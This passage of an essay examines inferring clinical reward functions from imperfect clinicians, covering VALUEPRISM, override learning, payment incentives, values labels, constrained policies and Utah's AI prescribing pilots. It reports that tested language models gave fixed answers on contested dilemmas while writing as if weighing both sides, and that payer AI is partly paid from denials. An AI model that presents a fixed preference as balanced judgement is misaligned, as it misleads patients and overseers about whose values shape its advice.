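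The pooled reward also depends on which clinicians are on staff and how many patients each one sees, though neither is evidence about surgery. If two of the clinicians who favour surgery retire and two who decline it replace them, the split becomes 40–60, the inferred value falls to −0.41, and the program does not recommend surgery to anyone. If the staff stay the same but the four who decline it see twice as many patients, the value is ln(60/80), or −0.29, with the same result.

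An analyst could fit a separate reward to each clinician, but the program would still have to use one of them. Following the majority would give the same answer as pooling their decisions. Picking a clinician's reward at random would preserve the 60–40 split. This is roughly what happens to patients now, since their treatment depends on which clinician they happen to see, but it is hard to defend as a way of giving advice.

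Some disagreement follows geography or culture, and a designer can address it by fitting the reward to each place. Harvard Medical School's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) reports that Isaac Kohane, the editor of the journal *NEJM AI*, wants developers to adjust models to local norms. *The Human Values Project* (Kohane, 2025) proposes an international effort to collect descriptive and normative decisions from clinicians, starting with triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. Comparing the two kinds of decision could show where clinicians' practice departs from their own standards. Local adjustment would not resolve the disagreement among the ten clinicians above, because they work on the same ward.

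### Fifty dilemmas and twenty-five physicians

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) introduces VALUEPRISM, a test built to measure this kind of disagreement. The test has 50 written cases, each with two medically reasonable options that serve different values. In one case, a physician must either hold a psychiatric patient against their will or let them go.

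The values are the four principles of a framework many medical schools teach. *Autonomy* means respecting the patient's wishes, *beneficence* acting in the patient's interest, *nonmaleficence* avoiding foreseeable harm, and *justice* sharing benefits and burdens fairly. The framework leaves them unranked by design.

A language model drafted the cases from published ones. Physicians reviewed 110 drafts and rejected 60, often because the right answer depended on medical evidence or because the dilemma was contrived. Another 25 physicians in the United States then chose an option in every remaining case.

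The physicians disagreed a great deal. Fleiss' kappa was 0.244, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option won more than 70% of the votes. Experienced physicians who read identical facts can therefore still choose differently, which hospital records can rarely establish. The figures don't show how often physicians disagree in ordinary practice, because the researchers chose cases without an accepted answer.

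To estimate priorities, the researchers gave each option a score for each value: +1 if it promotes the value, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it is neutral. They then fitted this model:

log-odds of option 1 = w_A Δ_A + w_B Δ_B + w_N Δ_N + w_J Δ_J

Each Δ is the first option's score minus the second's on one of the four values, and each w is the weight the decision-maker appears to give that value. This is the noisy-choice rule for a single decision, with ethical values in place of features such as blood pressure.

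Suppose surgery promotes beneficence, declining it promotes nonmaleficence, and nothing else differs. Then the log-odds of surgery are w_B − w_N. If a panel splits 60–40, its weights differ by 0.41, so a profile fitted to the whole panel has the same fault as the pooled reward. The researchers therefore also fitted each physician separately. Each physician gave only 50 yes-or-no answers, and 11 of the 25 had priorities that differed significantly from equal weights.

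Physicians also disagree about the scores. Eight physicians rescored the options without seeing the original scores, and any two of them agreed only 59% of the time (Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, was 0.527). Most disagreements were about whether an option involved a value, and only 17% were about whether it promoted or violated the value.

The weights depend on the scores. When the researchers refitted 12 language models' priorities with the new scores, the top value stayed the same for only six models, and the full order stayed the same for only two. The ranking of models by their distance from the physicians changed less. VALUEPRISM therefore gives stronger evidence that two decision-makers differ than that one of them puts autonomy first.

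### One model's values at scale

The researchers gave each case to the 12 language models ten times, using a setting that lets answers vary. They measured variation by entropy, which is 0 when all answers match and 1 when they split evenly. The median entropy across cases was 0 for 11 of the 12 models. For the physicians as a group, the median was 0.855, equivalent to a split of 18 to 7.

The models were no less consistent on cases that divided the physicians. The correlation between variation in the models' answers and disagreement among the physicians averaged −0.005. The models' written answers usually mentioned values on both sides before choosing one, so a reader could mistake a fixed preference for an open-minded judgement.

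A patient who dislikes one doctor's priorities can ask another doctor, but a hospital that uses one model applies the same priorities to every patient. The model's consistency, which was the main reason to expect a formula to beat the expert it came from, therefore removes a protection for patients. Chandak and colleagues warn that a single model, deployed unchecked, would amplify its values across many patients, and a program that maximises a pooled reward would do the same.

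The models differed from one another about as much as the physicians did. Four of them (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity Sonar Pro) were further from the physicians' pooled profile than 95% of individual physicians. These four gave autonomy between 6% and 13% of the total weight, compared with about 44% for the physician panel. Newer versions may behave differently, and the panel was made up of volunteers recruited mainly through academic hospitals.

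### Payment, protocols and skill

VALUEPRISM holds circumstances fixed so that values can explain the choices. On a real ward, circumstances vary, and some reflect other people's goals. Patients, clinicians, hospitals, insurers and governments often want different things, which Wachter (2026), in *Healthcare's Alignment Problem*, regards as healthcare's larger alignment problem. He thinks third-party payment has widened these differences. This is an example of what economists call the principal–agent problem, in which someone acts on another's behalf but has their own interests.

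*Learning from Disagreement* gives a heart failure example. A program advises a primary care clinician to start a 67-year-old patient on an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that cuts hospital admissions for heart failure by about 26%. The clinician refers the patient to a cardiologist instead. Under fee-for-service, which pays for each visit or procedure, the referral adds billable visits, and nobody loses money if treatment starts late.

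Suppose that starting the drug at once is worth 1 point more to the patient than referring, and that the income and lower legal risk from a referral are worth 1.5 points to the clinic. Starting the drug then has a net value of −0.5 relative to referring, and at β = 1 clinicians start it 38% of the time. An analyst who assumes that they care only about the patient will infer that referral is better for the patient. If a new contract removed the clinic's gain from referring, the same clinicians would start the drug 73% of the time, even though its benefit to the patient would be unchanged.

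Comparing patients with different insurance in one clinic probably wouldn't reveal the effect of payment. The researchers argue that clinicians rarely change their practice from one patient to the next according to who pays. Payment affects practice more slowly, by influencing which services an organisation sets up. A clinic that earns money from referrals may never write a protocol for starting the drug or hire a pharmacist to monitor it, so its clinicians never learn to prescribe it. An analyst would have to compare organisations, but their clinicians also differ in skill, which makes the effects of payment and skill hard to separate.

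Physicians' beliefs can also influence treatment, sometimes more than payment does. Chandak and colleagues cite 2019 research by Cutler and colleagues in which physicians' beliefs about proper treatment predicted regional differences in spending better than financial incentives or patients' preferences did. Some of those beliefs may be false, which would affect inferred rewards in the ways described earlier.

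A protocol can remove all evidence of what clinicians prefer. If a clinic requires a cardiologist's approval before anyone starts a patient on a drug, no primary care clinician will start it alone, whatever they think of it. An analyst who doesn't know about the rule will wrongly infer that they all dislike the drug.

Skill has a similar effect. The paper describes three hypothetical clinicians who get the same advice about the drug. An experienced internist checks the patient's kidney function and potassium, then accepts. A nurse practitioner two years out of training agrees with the evidence but has never started the drug alone, and refers the patient to be safe. A third clinician accepts without much thought, as she does with 95% of the advice she gets. A vote would favor the drug two to one, but only the internist's decision provides much evidence about whether the advice was right.

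### Learning from overrides

When a clinician rejects or changes a program's advice, the record contains both the rejected option and the one the clinician preferred, a comparison that ordinary treatment records lack. *Learning from Disagreement* proposes to use these overrides, but only after sorting them by cause, because each cause needs a different correction.

| Type of override | What happened | What the program should update |
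|---|---|---|
| Context | The clinician knew something missing from the record | Its description of the patient |
| Judgement | The clinician had the same facts and disagreed | The reward |
| Workflow | The clinician agreed but lacked time, staff or tools | Nothing |
| Protocol | A local rule required something else | Its description of the organisation |
| Capability | The clinician lacked the skill or confidence to act | Its estimate of the clinician's skill |

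Clinicians don't label their overrides by type, so the program has to estimate the type from the alternative they chose, their past overrides, their colleagues' decisions and any reasons they gave.

The proposal then extends the noisy-choice rule. The probability that a clinician prefers an alternative a′ to the recommended action r is:

P(a′ over r) = σ(β(κ) × [R(s, a′, c) − R(s, r, c)]), with β(κ) = β₀ + β₁κ

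Here σ is the S-shaped function from the earlier filtering methods, s is the patient's state and c is the organisation's context, including its payment contract. The new term, κ, is the clinician's capability in that area of medicine, from 0 to 1. The higher κ is, the more closely the clinician's choices follow value. When the program fits the reward, it also weights each decision in proportion to β(κ), so more capable clinicians' decisions have more influence.

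The weighting is meant to prevent what the researchers call *suppression bias*. Suppose 35 of 50 primary care doctors refer patients instead of prescribing the heart failure drug because they are unsure how to use it, and 15 skilled ones prescribe it. A program that counts every doctor equally infers that referral has a higher reward by ln(35/15), or about 0.85, and stops recommending the drug. It would be better to keep recommending it and help the doctors use it, for example with a checklist and a dosing schedule.

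The researchers say their method is robust to this bias "by construction", but that depends on numbers they don't supply. If the 35 doctors have a κ of 0.2, as in the paper, and the 15 have a κ of 0.9, then setting β₀ to 0.5 and β₁ to 2 gives weights of 0.9 and 2.3. The totals are 31.5 against the drug and 34.5 for it, a narrow margin in its favor. If β₀ and β₁ are both 1, the totals are 42 against and 28.5 for, and the program still suppresses the drug. For the total to favor the drug, each skilled doctor's weight must be more than 2.33 times that of each other doctor.

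Estimating κ is also difficult, because the program rates a clinician's capability partly by how well its current reward predicts that clinician's choices. In the surgery example, the pooled reward favours surgery, so it predicts the choices of the six clinicians who choose surgery better than those of the four who decline it. The four would get a lower κ and count for less in the next fit, which would move the reward further towards surgery. The judgement category is meant to protect this kind of dissent, but the program identifies lack of skill partly by comparing a clinician with colleagues it rates as capable, so it could classify a principled minority as unskilled.

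The researchers recognise that the method is circular. They propose to test each reward on patients outside the training data and reject it if the actions it favours are associated with worse outcomes. The test could help with the heart failure drug, provided the analysts can separate the drug's effect from differences between patients. It couldn't settle the surgery dispute, which is about which outcome matters more.

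A program's mistakes can also go unnoticed, because once it stops recommending something, clinicians can no longer accept or override that advice, and there is no new evidence to correct the mistake. The paper suggests occasionally showing recommendations that the program now rates poorly, and checking for advice that has disappeared.

The paper reports no validation yet but describes it as under way. Its authors work at a company, Altitude, and developed the method in a single deployment under outcome-based payment contracts.

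### Do outcome-based contracts serve patients?

The paper argues that a program can learn a reward aligned with patients' long-term health only where payment rewards outcomes. Its clearest example is ACCESS, a US Medicare payment model. As the paper describes it, ACCESS measures each patient at the start and pays if the patient reaches a target, such as controlled blood pressure, within a year.

Such a contract does remove one distortion, because a clinic earns nothing extra by sending the heart failure patient to a cardiologist, and a patient who improves early needs less work from the clinic for the rest of the year. Each payment also comes with a measured result that analysts can use.

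But a target also creates distortions. Suppose a contract pays a clinic only when a patient's HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over about three months, falls below 7.5%. If one patient goes from 7.7% to 7.4% and another from 11% to 8%, the second improvement probably does more good, but only the first earns a payment. A clinic with limited staff has a reason to concentrate on patients near the threshold, and a program that learned from the clinic's choices would assign the most value to treating those patients.

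The paper's own list of failures also weakens the claim. It describes an organisation under an outcome-based contract whose clinicians have learned to refer too few patients to cardiologists. The program learns from their overrides, so it recommends fewer referrals and misses patients who need one. Fee-for-service has the opposite effect, encouraging too many referrals, but in both cases the inferred reward reflects the payer's influence.

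Many contracts called "value-based" still pay more for recording extra diagnoses, or reward good paperwork. Insurance claims and medical records often miss a slow loss of function or a poorer quality of life, so a contract that depends on them can't reward preventing either. The paper acknowledges both problems, and also warns that if skilled clinicians share a bias, giving those clinicians more weight will strengthen it.

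Payment targets also don't account for patients' values. A patient who would rather live with slightly high blood pressure than feel dizzy on a third drug counts as a failure under the contract, even if the clinician did what the patient wanted.

The proposal's reward also takes the contract, c, as an input. The researchers say the right action includes "both clinical value and economic context". Two patients with the same illness and wishes could therefore get different advice because different organisations treat them. Elsewhere the researchers say the program should learn the clinically correct action, whoever pays. A designer can satisfy both statements only if the program keeps the payment effect in a separate term and removes it before making recommendations.

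The case for these contracts is therefore weaker than the paper claims. They may well be better than fee-for-service for heart failure drugs, but showing that would require evidence about particular contracts, and the paper does not compare rewards learned under the two systems.

### What hospitals and payers may fairly ask

Recommendations should keep some institutional goals, because clinicians speak for the patient they are treating and someone also has to consider other patients. VALUEPRISM includes this concern in its definition of justice, which covers whether a choice distributes benefits, risks and resources fairly across patients.

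Suppose a hospital has one free intensive care bed and two patients who could use it. The bed would cut the first patient's risk of death from 10% to 8%, and the second's from 50% to 30%. A program that considers each patient alone would recommend the bed for both. The hospital can reasonably give it to the second patient, whose risk would fall by 20 percentage points rather than 2.

A designer can represent this by setting a threshold and recommending the bed only when the benefit exceeds it. Any threshold between 2 and 20 percentage points gives the right answer here. When beds are plentiful, the threshold should fall to zero. This is a good reason to keep it separate from the inferred reward, because a system that learned its reward on a crowded ward would otherwise continue to withhold beds on an empty one. Using a threshold also requires measuring the benefit in known units, which an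 inferred reward lacks.

An insurer could add a penalty for every scan to raise its profits, and a hospital could add a bonus for its most lucrative operation. Both would have the same mathematical form as a penalty for using a scarce bed, but the reasons differ. The bed penalty frees the bed for a patient with a stronger claim, applies equally to rich and poor, and can be stated openly and defended, whereas a bonus for profitable surgery has no comparable defence.

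Many cases fall between these. A public insurer that refuses an expensive drug may be saving money for treatments that help more people, or just cutting its budget. Healthcare Innovation's *Why Value Alignment Is Becoming Healthcare AI’s Defining Issue* reports a speaker's point that a guideline's preferred therapy is of little use to patients who can't get it. A program should consider access when recommending treatment, without treating the lack of access as evidence that the therapy is worse.

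Payers already use software to make such decisions. In six states, Medicare is testing WISeR, a program in which AI companies help decide in advance whether Medicare will pay for a treatment. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), Medicare pays the companies partly out of the savings from denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests and clinician review raised that to 84%, so clinicians approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not.

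The payment scheme gives companies a reason to prefer denials, but it may not have caused the low approval rate. A cautious program might also approve few cases because it passes every unclear one to a human. Harvard Medical School reports Kohane's estimate that even a 3% fall in approvals across the whole system could redirect billions of dollars.

### Labels that disclose a model's values

If institutions' goals can enter a recommendation unnoticed, one remedy is to disclose them. *The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI*, a 2026 paper in *NEJM AI*, proposes doing this with a label called Values In the Model (VIM). The paper comes from the Responsible AI for Social and Ethical Healthcare project, and Kohane led the work, according to the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*.

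The paper gives the example of a 60-year-old man with back pain. A system shaped by a fee-for-service hospital recommends a scan, which could rule out a rare disease and would also earn the hospital money. A system tuned by an insurer recommends waiting and physical therapy. Clinicians could defend either recommendation, so the patient cannot tell from the advice alone whose interests shaped it. The growth hormone case raises the same problem.

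Part of the label would come from developers, who would state whether they had designed the system to take a particular point of view, such as that of a hospital paid for each service. The rest would come from testing the system on a large library of cases in which values conflict. Patients, clinicians, insurers and others would answer the same cases, and the label would show which group's answers were closest to the system's. For example, a system's answers might match those of most insurers but differ from those of most patients.

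Basu further divides the label into *allocative* values, which concern resources and business models, and *individual-care* values, which concern matters such as a patient's tolerance for risk. Separating the two would let a hospital see whether a system recommends fewer scans to save money or to spare patients unnecessary procedures.

Basu's experiment was partly meant to produce data for such labels, and its results suggest that a single overall score would be inadequate. When no preference was stated, GPT-5.2 rated its advice 4 out of 5 for aggressiveness in the heart case and 3 in the cancer case, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet rated its advice 2 in both. Because there was only one case per specialty, the difference between GPT-5.2's scores may reflect the cases more than the specialties.

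In *What do LLMs value?*, Chandak, Healey and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to compare blood sugar records from simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The newer models' rankings correlated more strongly with an index based on clinicians' judgements. Yet some models weighed mildly low and mildly high blood sugar differently from the index, which a label reporting only the strong correlation would not show.

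The disagreement over VALUEPRISM's scores is a more serious obstacle. If physicians can't agree on which values an option serves, a label such as "puts autonomy first" may depend on who did the scoring. It would be safer to report what a system chose, for example that it recommended involuntary treatment in eight of ten cases where most patients opposed it. Developers could also train a system on the test cases once these became public, so someone would have to keep replacing them. Basu notes that those who proposed the scheme could find no existing organisation with the expertise to run it.

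*Building Trust* (2026), a study in Michigan that asked members of the public to deliberate about health AI, found strong support for labels. US regulation is moving away from requiring them. Since January 2025, certified health record software has had to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool it offers, including who built it, who paid for it and what data it learned from. Nonalgorithmic reports that a rule finalised in October 2026 removes this requirement, effective 28 December.

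The government's reasons included the cost to developers and how rarely clinicians opened the information while treating patients. A large majority of public comments opposed the change, and some commenters replied that the main readers were the hospital staff who choose and monitor software. Under the new rule, those staff will have to write the same questions into their contracts with developers.

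## Limited ways to use an inferred reward in treatment advice

Even when a hospital knows whose values shaped an inferred reward, it must still decide how much the reward should influence treatment. There are several uses between describing past practice and choosing the next treatment, and each relaxes one of the four premises behind a full recommendation.

| Use | What goes in | What the clinician sees | Premise it relaxes | How it can still fail |
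|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit prompt | The inferred reward and a clinician's decision | A request to review the decision | The reward contains no mistakes | A mistake that most clinicians make doesn't look unusual |
| Adjustable weights | The inferred weights and people's corrections | The trade-offs behind the advice | The aims suit this patient | People may accept the first number they see |
| Starting estimate | The inferred reward and trial results | Advice that changes as trials report | The reward contains no mistakes | Thousands of similar records can outweigh a good trial |
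| Limit from practice | A measured outcome and past treatments | Advice close to usual care | The reward is reliable outside recorded practice | The limit can protect common mistakes |
| Several options | A reward and a margin for near-equal results | A short list of treatments | The aims suit this patient | The list can omit what the patient would choose |

### Prompts, adjustable weights and trial results

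With audit prompts, a senior colleague reviews decisions that look unlikely under the inferred reward. A program using the noisy-choice rule could flag any decision it gives a probability below 5%. If clinicians give a vasopressor to 97 of 100 similar patients, the other three decisions go to the reviewer, who can look in the chart for a reason, such as a bad reaction to the drug. The reward doesn't have to be right about these three patients. But the prompts can't catch a mistake that most clinicians make, so reviewers would also need to read a random sample of unflagged decisions and compare them with trial evidence.

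A program could also show the trade-offs in its reward and let clinicians and patients change them. The raw weights would mean little because their scale is arbitrary, but their ratios can be stated in everyday terms. Suppose the weights imply that one extra day of life makes up for three days of severe nausea. A drug that adds 60 days of life and causes 90 days of severe nausea is worth 60 − 90/3, or 30 extra days of life. For a patient who would accept only one day of nausea for each extra day of life, the drug is worth 60 − 90, or −30 days, so the program would recommend against it.

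Di Palma and colleagues argue that people should be able to question a system's objective as well as its result. Adjustable weights would let them do so, but the default weights could still sway a patient who has no firm view. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI advice for trauma teams, one participant thought that "we quickly start to anchor on the AI unconsciously".

Designers can also treat the inferred reward as a starting estimate and revise it when trial results become available. In the earlier example, clinicians valued an avoided death at 100 and a drug's burden at 4, and prescribed as if the drug prevented 6 deaths per 100 patients. Suppose a trial finds that it prevents 2, with a standard error of 1, and the analyst gives the clinicians' figure a standard error of 3. Weighting each figure by one over its squared standard error gives a combined estimate of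 2.4 deaths prevented per 100 patients. The drug has to prevent 4 to be worth its burden, so the program stops recommending it.

An analyst with thousands of records might instead give the clinicians' figure a standard error of 0.5. The combined estimate would then be 5.2, and the program would keep recommending the drug. The records show precisely what clinicians believe, but that precision is not evidence that the belief is accurate. A trial also can't correct the burden of 4, because it is a value judgement.

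### Rewards that keep a policy near recorded practice

Designers who reward a measured outcome can use clinicians' records to limit how far the policy departs from ordinary care. Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation*, turn this limit into a test of the reward itself. A designer proposes a reward, and a program finds the policy that maximises it. The reward is *admissible* if the policy meets two conditions:

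clinicians' total / (1 + ε) ≤ policy's estimated total ≤ clinicians' total / (1 − ε)

lower bound on the policy's total ≥ (1 − Δ) × policy's estimated total

The first condition makes the reward *consistent* with past behaviour, and the second makes it *evaluable* from old records. Both use totals under the proposed reward, with the policy's total estimated by importance sampling. The true total very probably exceeds the lower bound.

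Suppose clinicians earn 10 points under a proposed reward, with ε = 0.25 and Δ = 0.2. The policy's estimated total must then lie between 8 and 13.3. If the estimate is 12, its lower bound must be at least 9.6. A policy with a lower bound of 7 would fail, perhaps because few patients received care similar to what it recommends. A policy with an estimate of 20 fails however strong the evidence for it. Because the conditions compare only total rewards, a policy can also pass while treating some patients very differently from how clinicians would.

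Prasad and colleagues first tried the method on a simulated map, where an expert headed for the top-right corner but sometimes stepped left by mistake. With strict thresholds, the method admitted only the true reward. With looser thresholds, policies that favoured moving left were easier to evaluate than those that favoured moving down, because the records contained the expert's leftward mistakes. Policies that repeat a frequent clinical error could be easier to evaluate for the same reason.

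They then designed a reward for taking patients off ventilators, using 6,883 admissions from MIMIC-III. It penalized spending more than 48 hours on the ventilator, reinserting the breathing tube, and abnormal readings off the ventilator. A program searched for the nearest admissible reward from each of four starting points.

| Starting reward | Effective sample size before | Effective sample size after |
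|---|---|---|
| Time on the ventilator only | 2.0 | 13.3 |
| Putting the tube back only | 24.6 | 32.7 |
| Abnormal readings only | 113.1 | 119.1 |
| All three equally | 79.9 | 95.6 |

Every search made the policy easier to evaluate, but 13.3 patients are still far too few to judge a policy. Prasad and colleagues also used loose thresholds, setting ε and Δ at 0.9, which in the example above would allow any estimate from 5.3 to 100. In the search that started from abnormal readings, the final weight on putting the tube back was −0.06, which turns the penalty for doing so into a small bonus.

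Most of the admissible rewards put a large weight on abnormal readings, so they favour keeping patients on the ventilator for longer. Prasad and colleagues note that clinicians tend to be too cautious about weaning, and suggest that admissible rewards may reveal this bias. That would be useful in an audit, but limiting a program that recommends treatment to these rewards would preserve part of a bias the designer may want to change.

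Later algorithms build similar limits into the learning process. Batch-constrained and conservative Q-learning discourage treatments with little support in the records. In their survey, Perera and colleagues credit both methods with making policies more reliable.

A policy that performs well on average can still give poor advice for difficult patients. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a program that finds 100 similar cases and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. On the records of 6,928 patients, its policy scored 2.97 points higher than the clinicians' (95% confidence interval, 1.22 to 4.61). For patients whose plausible treatments varied widely, it scored 1.43 points lower. That shortfall could be due to chance, but the program's advantage was significantly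 smaller for these patients than for the rest. Such a policy could meet conditions based on average totals, which would not show that it does worst for the patients clinicians most want help with.

### Offering several near-equal treatments

A program that recommends only one treatment may not show whether others were nearly as good. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Tang, Modi and colleagues, 2020) proposes a *set-valued policy*, which gives a set of treatments for each patient state. The clinician and patient then choose among them based on factors the reward leaves out, such as side effects or cost.

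The set has to be acceptable even if people make the worst permitted choice every time. Its value in state s is therefore the lowest long-run value of any treatment in it:

V(s) = min Q(s, a), over the treatments a in the set

Here Q also assumes the worst permitted choice at every later step. The policy is near-optimal if, in every state:

V(s) ≥ (1 − ζ) × V*(s)

V* is the best possible value and ζ is the margin. Tang and colleagues make the margin a proportion because a fixed loss that is acceptable for a fairly healthy patient could be devastating for a very sick one.

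Suppose a patient faces two decisions, the best pair of choices is worth 100 points, and ζ is 0.05. Each decision has an alternative that lowers the total by 4 points. Either alternative alone leaves 96, so a program that checks each decision separately would offer both. Taking both would leave 92, which is outside the margin. Tang and colleagues' method avoids this by counting possible later losses. It keeps the alternative at the second decision and excludes the one at the first, because taking the first could then lead to 92.

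They prove that such a policy exists and is unique if patients never return to an earlier state and no reward is negative. Neither condition held in their sepsis study, where patients could return to earlier states and death scored −100. The study covered 20,940 patients and 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. Its reward was based on survival, not on clinicians' inferred aims. With ζ at 0.05, half of the states had more than one recommended treatment. Under one estimator, the best single-treatment policy was worth 91.6 and the set-valued policy 84.3, a loss of 8%. Under another, the values were 92.2 and 89.7, a loss of 3%.

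Most of the alternatives were neighbouring doses, which is plausible. But the program also rated very high doses of both treatments as nearly equal to no treatment. Tang and colleagues suggest that some patients are so ill that intensive treatment and no treatment lead to similar outcomes. If so, the choice between intensive treatment and comfort care should depend on the patient's values. Sparse data may instead have made the ratings wrong, as in the earlier sepsis studies, in which case the list would include a dangerous option.

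Templin and colleagues also point out that the method lets people choose only among treatments that are almost equal under the reward. A patient might accept a much lower chance of survival to avoid a ventilator, but a list with a 5% margin would leave that choice out. A wider margin would include it, along with treatments that other patients would consider clearly worse.

### How clinicians respond to treatment advice

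Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, observed 24 intensive care clinicians using a retrained version of the AI Clinician. Each clinician made decisions about four patients while thinking aloud, and received the program's advice for three of them. The researchers picked cases in which the program disagreed with common practice.

Seven clinicians ignored the advice, three accepted or rejected it as a whole, and two always followed at least part of it. The other twelve negotiated, for example by accepting a vasopressor but adding fluid. Explanations made the program seem more useful but did not change how often clinicians agreed with its advice. About 42% of clinicians' decisions fully matched the advice, compared with 33% when they had not seen it.

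One display showed how often other clinicians had chosen each treatment. Some participants found this reassuring, but others feared it would steer novices towards common errors. An inferred reward could steer them the same way, but less visibly. Eleven participants also wanted bedside information that the program lacked, such as an ultrasound scan or the effect of raising the patient's legs, which helps show whether giving fluid will work.

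In the 2026 experiment, Sivaraman and colleagues tested whether advice improves decisions. They gave 228 US critical care physicians up to six complex sepsis cases each, with advice on all but one. Five experts had already rated every possible treatment.

| What physicians saw | Chose a top-rated treatment | Expected if they always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommendation | 56.3% | 31.8% |
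| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than they would have by always following it. When the recommendation was poor, they often chose a neighbouring treatment that the experts rated more highly. However, no type of advice gave significantly better results than no advice, and the only significant difference was between showing one recommendation and showing options to avoid.

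These results weaken the case for using a list of options as a safeguard. The list left physicians more room for judgement, but they did no better with it than alone, and some found conflicting suggestions confusing. Warnings carried the risk of steering physicians away from good treatments. When the options to avoid included good treatments, physicians chose a listed treatment in 4.1% of decisions, down from 15.5%. An audit prompt shown before a clinician acts could have the same effect, which is a reason to send prompts to a reviewer afterwards.

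### The clinician's final say

Defenders of treatment programs often reply that a flawed reward does no harm as long as a clinician makes the final decision. The physicians who improved on poor recommendations are evidence for this, as is *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, which reports a randomised trial of the medical language model AMIE. General cardiologists found clinically significant invented details in 6.5% of AMIE's responses. They usually caught these details, and assessments made by a cardiologist together with the model contained fewer errors overall.

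Other experiments show clinicians following bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The drop may be smaller in practice, because the system was simulated and first gave ten correct suggestions, which built the radiologists' trust. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues found that biased advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate even when it came with a visual explanation.

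In these experiments, clinicians knew enough that they could have recognised the errors. But an inferred reward can also contain errors that clinicians share. Suppose a program makes 100 bad recommendations, and clinicians catch 80% of those that conflict with their beliefs. If all 100 conflict, 20 get through. If 70 instead come from a false belief that the clinicians also hold, they catch only 24 of the other 30, so 76 get through.

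Clinicians may also hesitate to reject advice they doubt. Participants in the trauma study worried that ignoring a recommendation could make colleagues distrust them or have legal consequences. Di Palma and colleagues add that clinicians can't oversee a system properly unless the hospital gives them enough time and information to inspect its output. Giving clinicians the final say therefore helps catch conspicuous errors, but a hospital needs evidence independent of their judgement, such as trial results, to catch errors that clinicians and the system share.

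### Evidence for each increase in influence

A program can start by running silently, producing advice for current patients that their clinicians do not see. Researchers can then find out whether the data arrive in time, which patients get unusual advice, and whether refitting the reward changes the recommendations. Before this stage, the reward should predict decisions that were not used to fit it, and clinicians should have checked it for implausible aims.

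Audit prompts need evidence that they find real problems. Reviewers could examine flagged and randomly chosen decisions without knowing which are which. The prompts would be worth the reviewers' time if problems were much more common in flagged decisions, say 30 of 100 compared with 5 of 100 random ones, but not if the two rates were similar.

Before clinicians see advice at the bedside, researchers should test it on simulated cases that include deliberately wrong recommendations. They should compare clinicians' decisions with and without the advice, as Sivaraman and colleagues did, and check whether patients understand any weights they can adjust. A small, closely supervised study on a ward could follow. Di Palma and colleagues point to the DECIDE-AI guidelines for early clinical evaluation, SPIRIT-AI for trial protocols and CONSORT-AI for trial reports.

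Before recommendations are used routinely, they need a randomised trial that measures survival and other outcomes that matter to patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 20% to 18%, a trial would need about 6,000 patients in each group. The trial would need more if researchers randomised whole wards, which may be necessary because clinicians who learn from the advice could apply it to patients in the comparison group.

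The trial should also compare the program with a simple reminder to reconsider the treatment. In the 2026 experiment, seven physicians wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the case. One felt that "someone else was watching over me judging my decision". If a reminder works just as well, the hospital doesn't need the inferred reward.

### Staged review in Utah and legal oversight

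Utah already requires staged physician review for programs that issue or renew prescriptions, which shows how a regulator can gradually increase a program's influence. Public descriptions of these programs refer to preapproved or guideline-based treatment, not inferred rewards. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state's AI office and the relevant regulator can agree to adjust how a rule applies to a particular product for a limited, supervised period.

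ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a one-year pilot by Nolla Health for new acne prescriptions. The program can choose only preapproved topical treatments and doesn't cover severe acne. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes Doctronic's pilot for renewing prescriptions, and the Utah Department of Commerce sets out the conditions for a similar pilot by Legion Health.

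| Program | Physicians review before the prescription goes out | Physicians review afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Daily for the next stage of 500 patients, then a weekly sample |
| Doctronic | First 250 renewals in each drug class | A random sample of about 10% |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests, with more than 98% agreement required | Next 1,000 requests, with more than 99% agreement required, then a monthly sample |

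Early review can catch frequent problems but may miss rare ones. If a program harms one patient in 200, there is a 61% chance that none of the first 100 patients will be harmed. Agreement with clinicians is also a weak test of benefit, because a program can match their decisions by repeating their mistakes. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations, and Deseret News (2026) reports Doctronic's figure of 99%. Legion's monthly reports must also include complaints and adverse health outcomes, which could expose problems that agreement rates miss.

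In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about Doctronic's pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's program is a medical device that needs review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In their 2023 paper, Sivaraman and colleagues cited recent FDA guidance that systems such as the AI Clinician should be regulated as medical devices.

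Italy's Law 132 of 2025 gives patients a right to information about the use of AI in their care and leaves the decision with medical professionals. Di Palma and colleagues think patients should learn what the system contributed and whether it changed the proposed treatment, rather than receive only a general notice. A clinician using a program with an inferred reward would have to explain that the advice partly reflects how other clinicians treated other patients.

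## What the clinical case shows about learning values from imperfect experts

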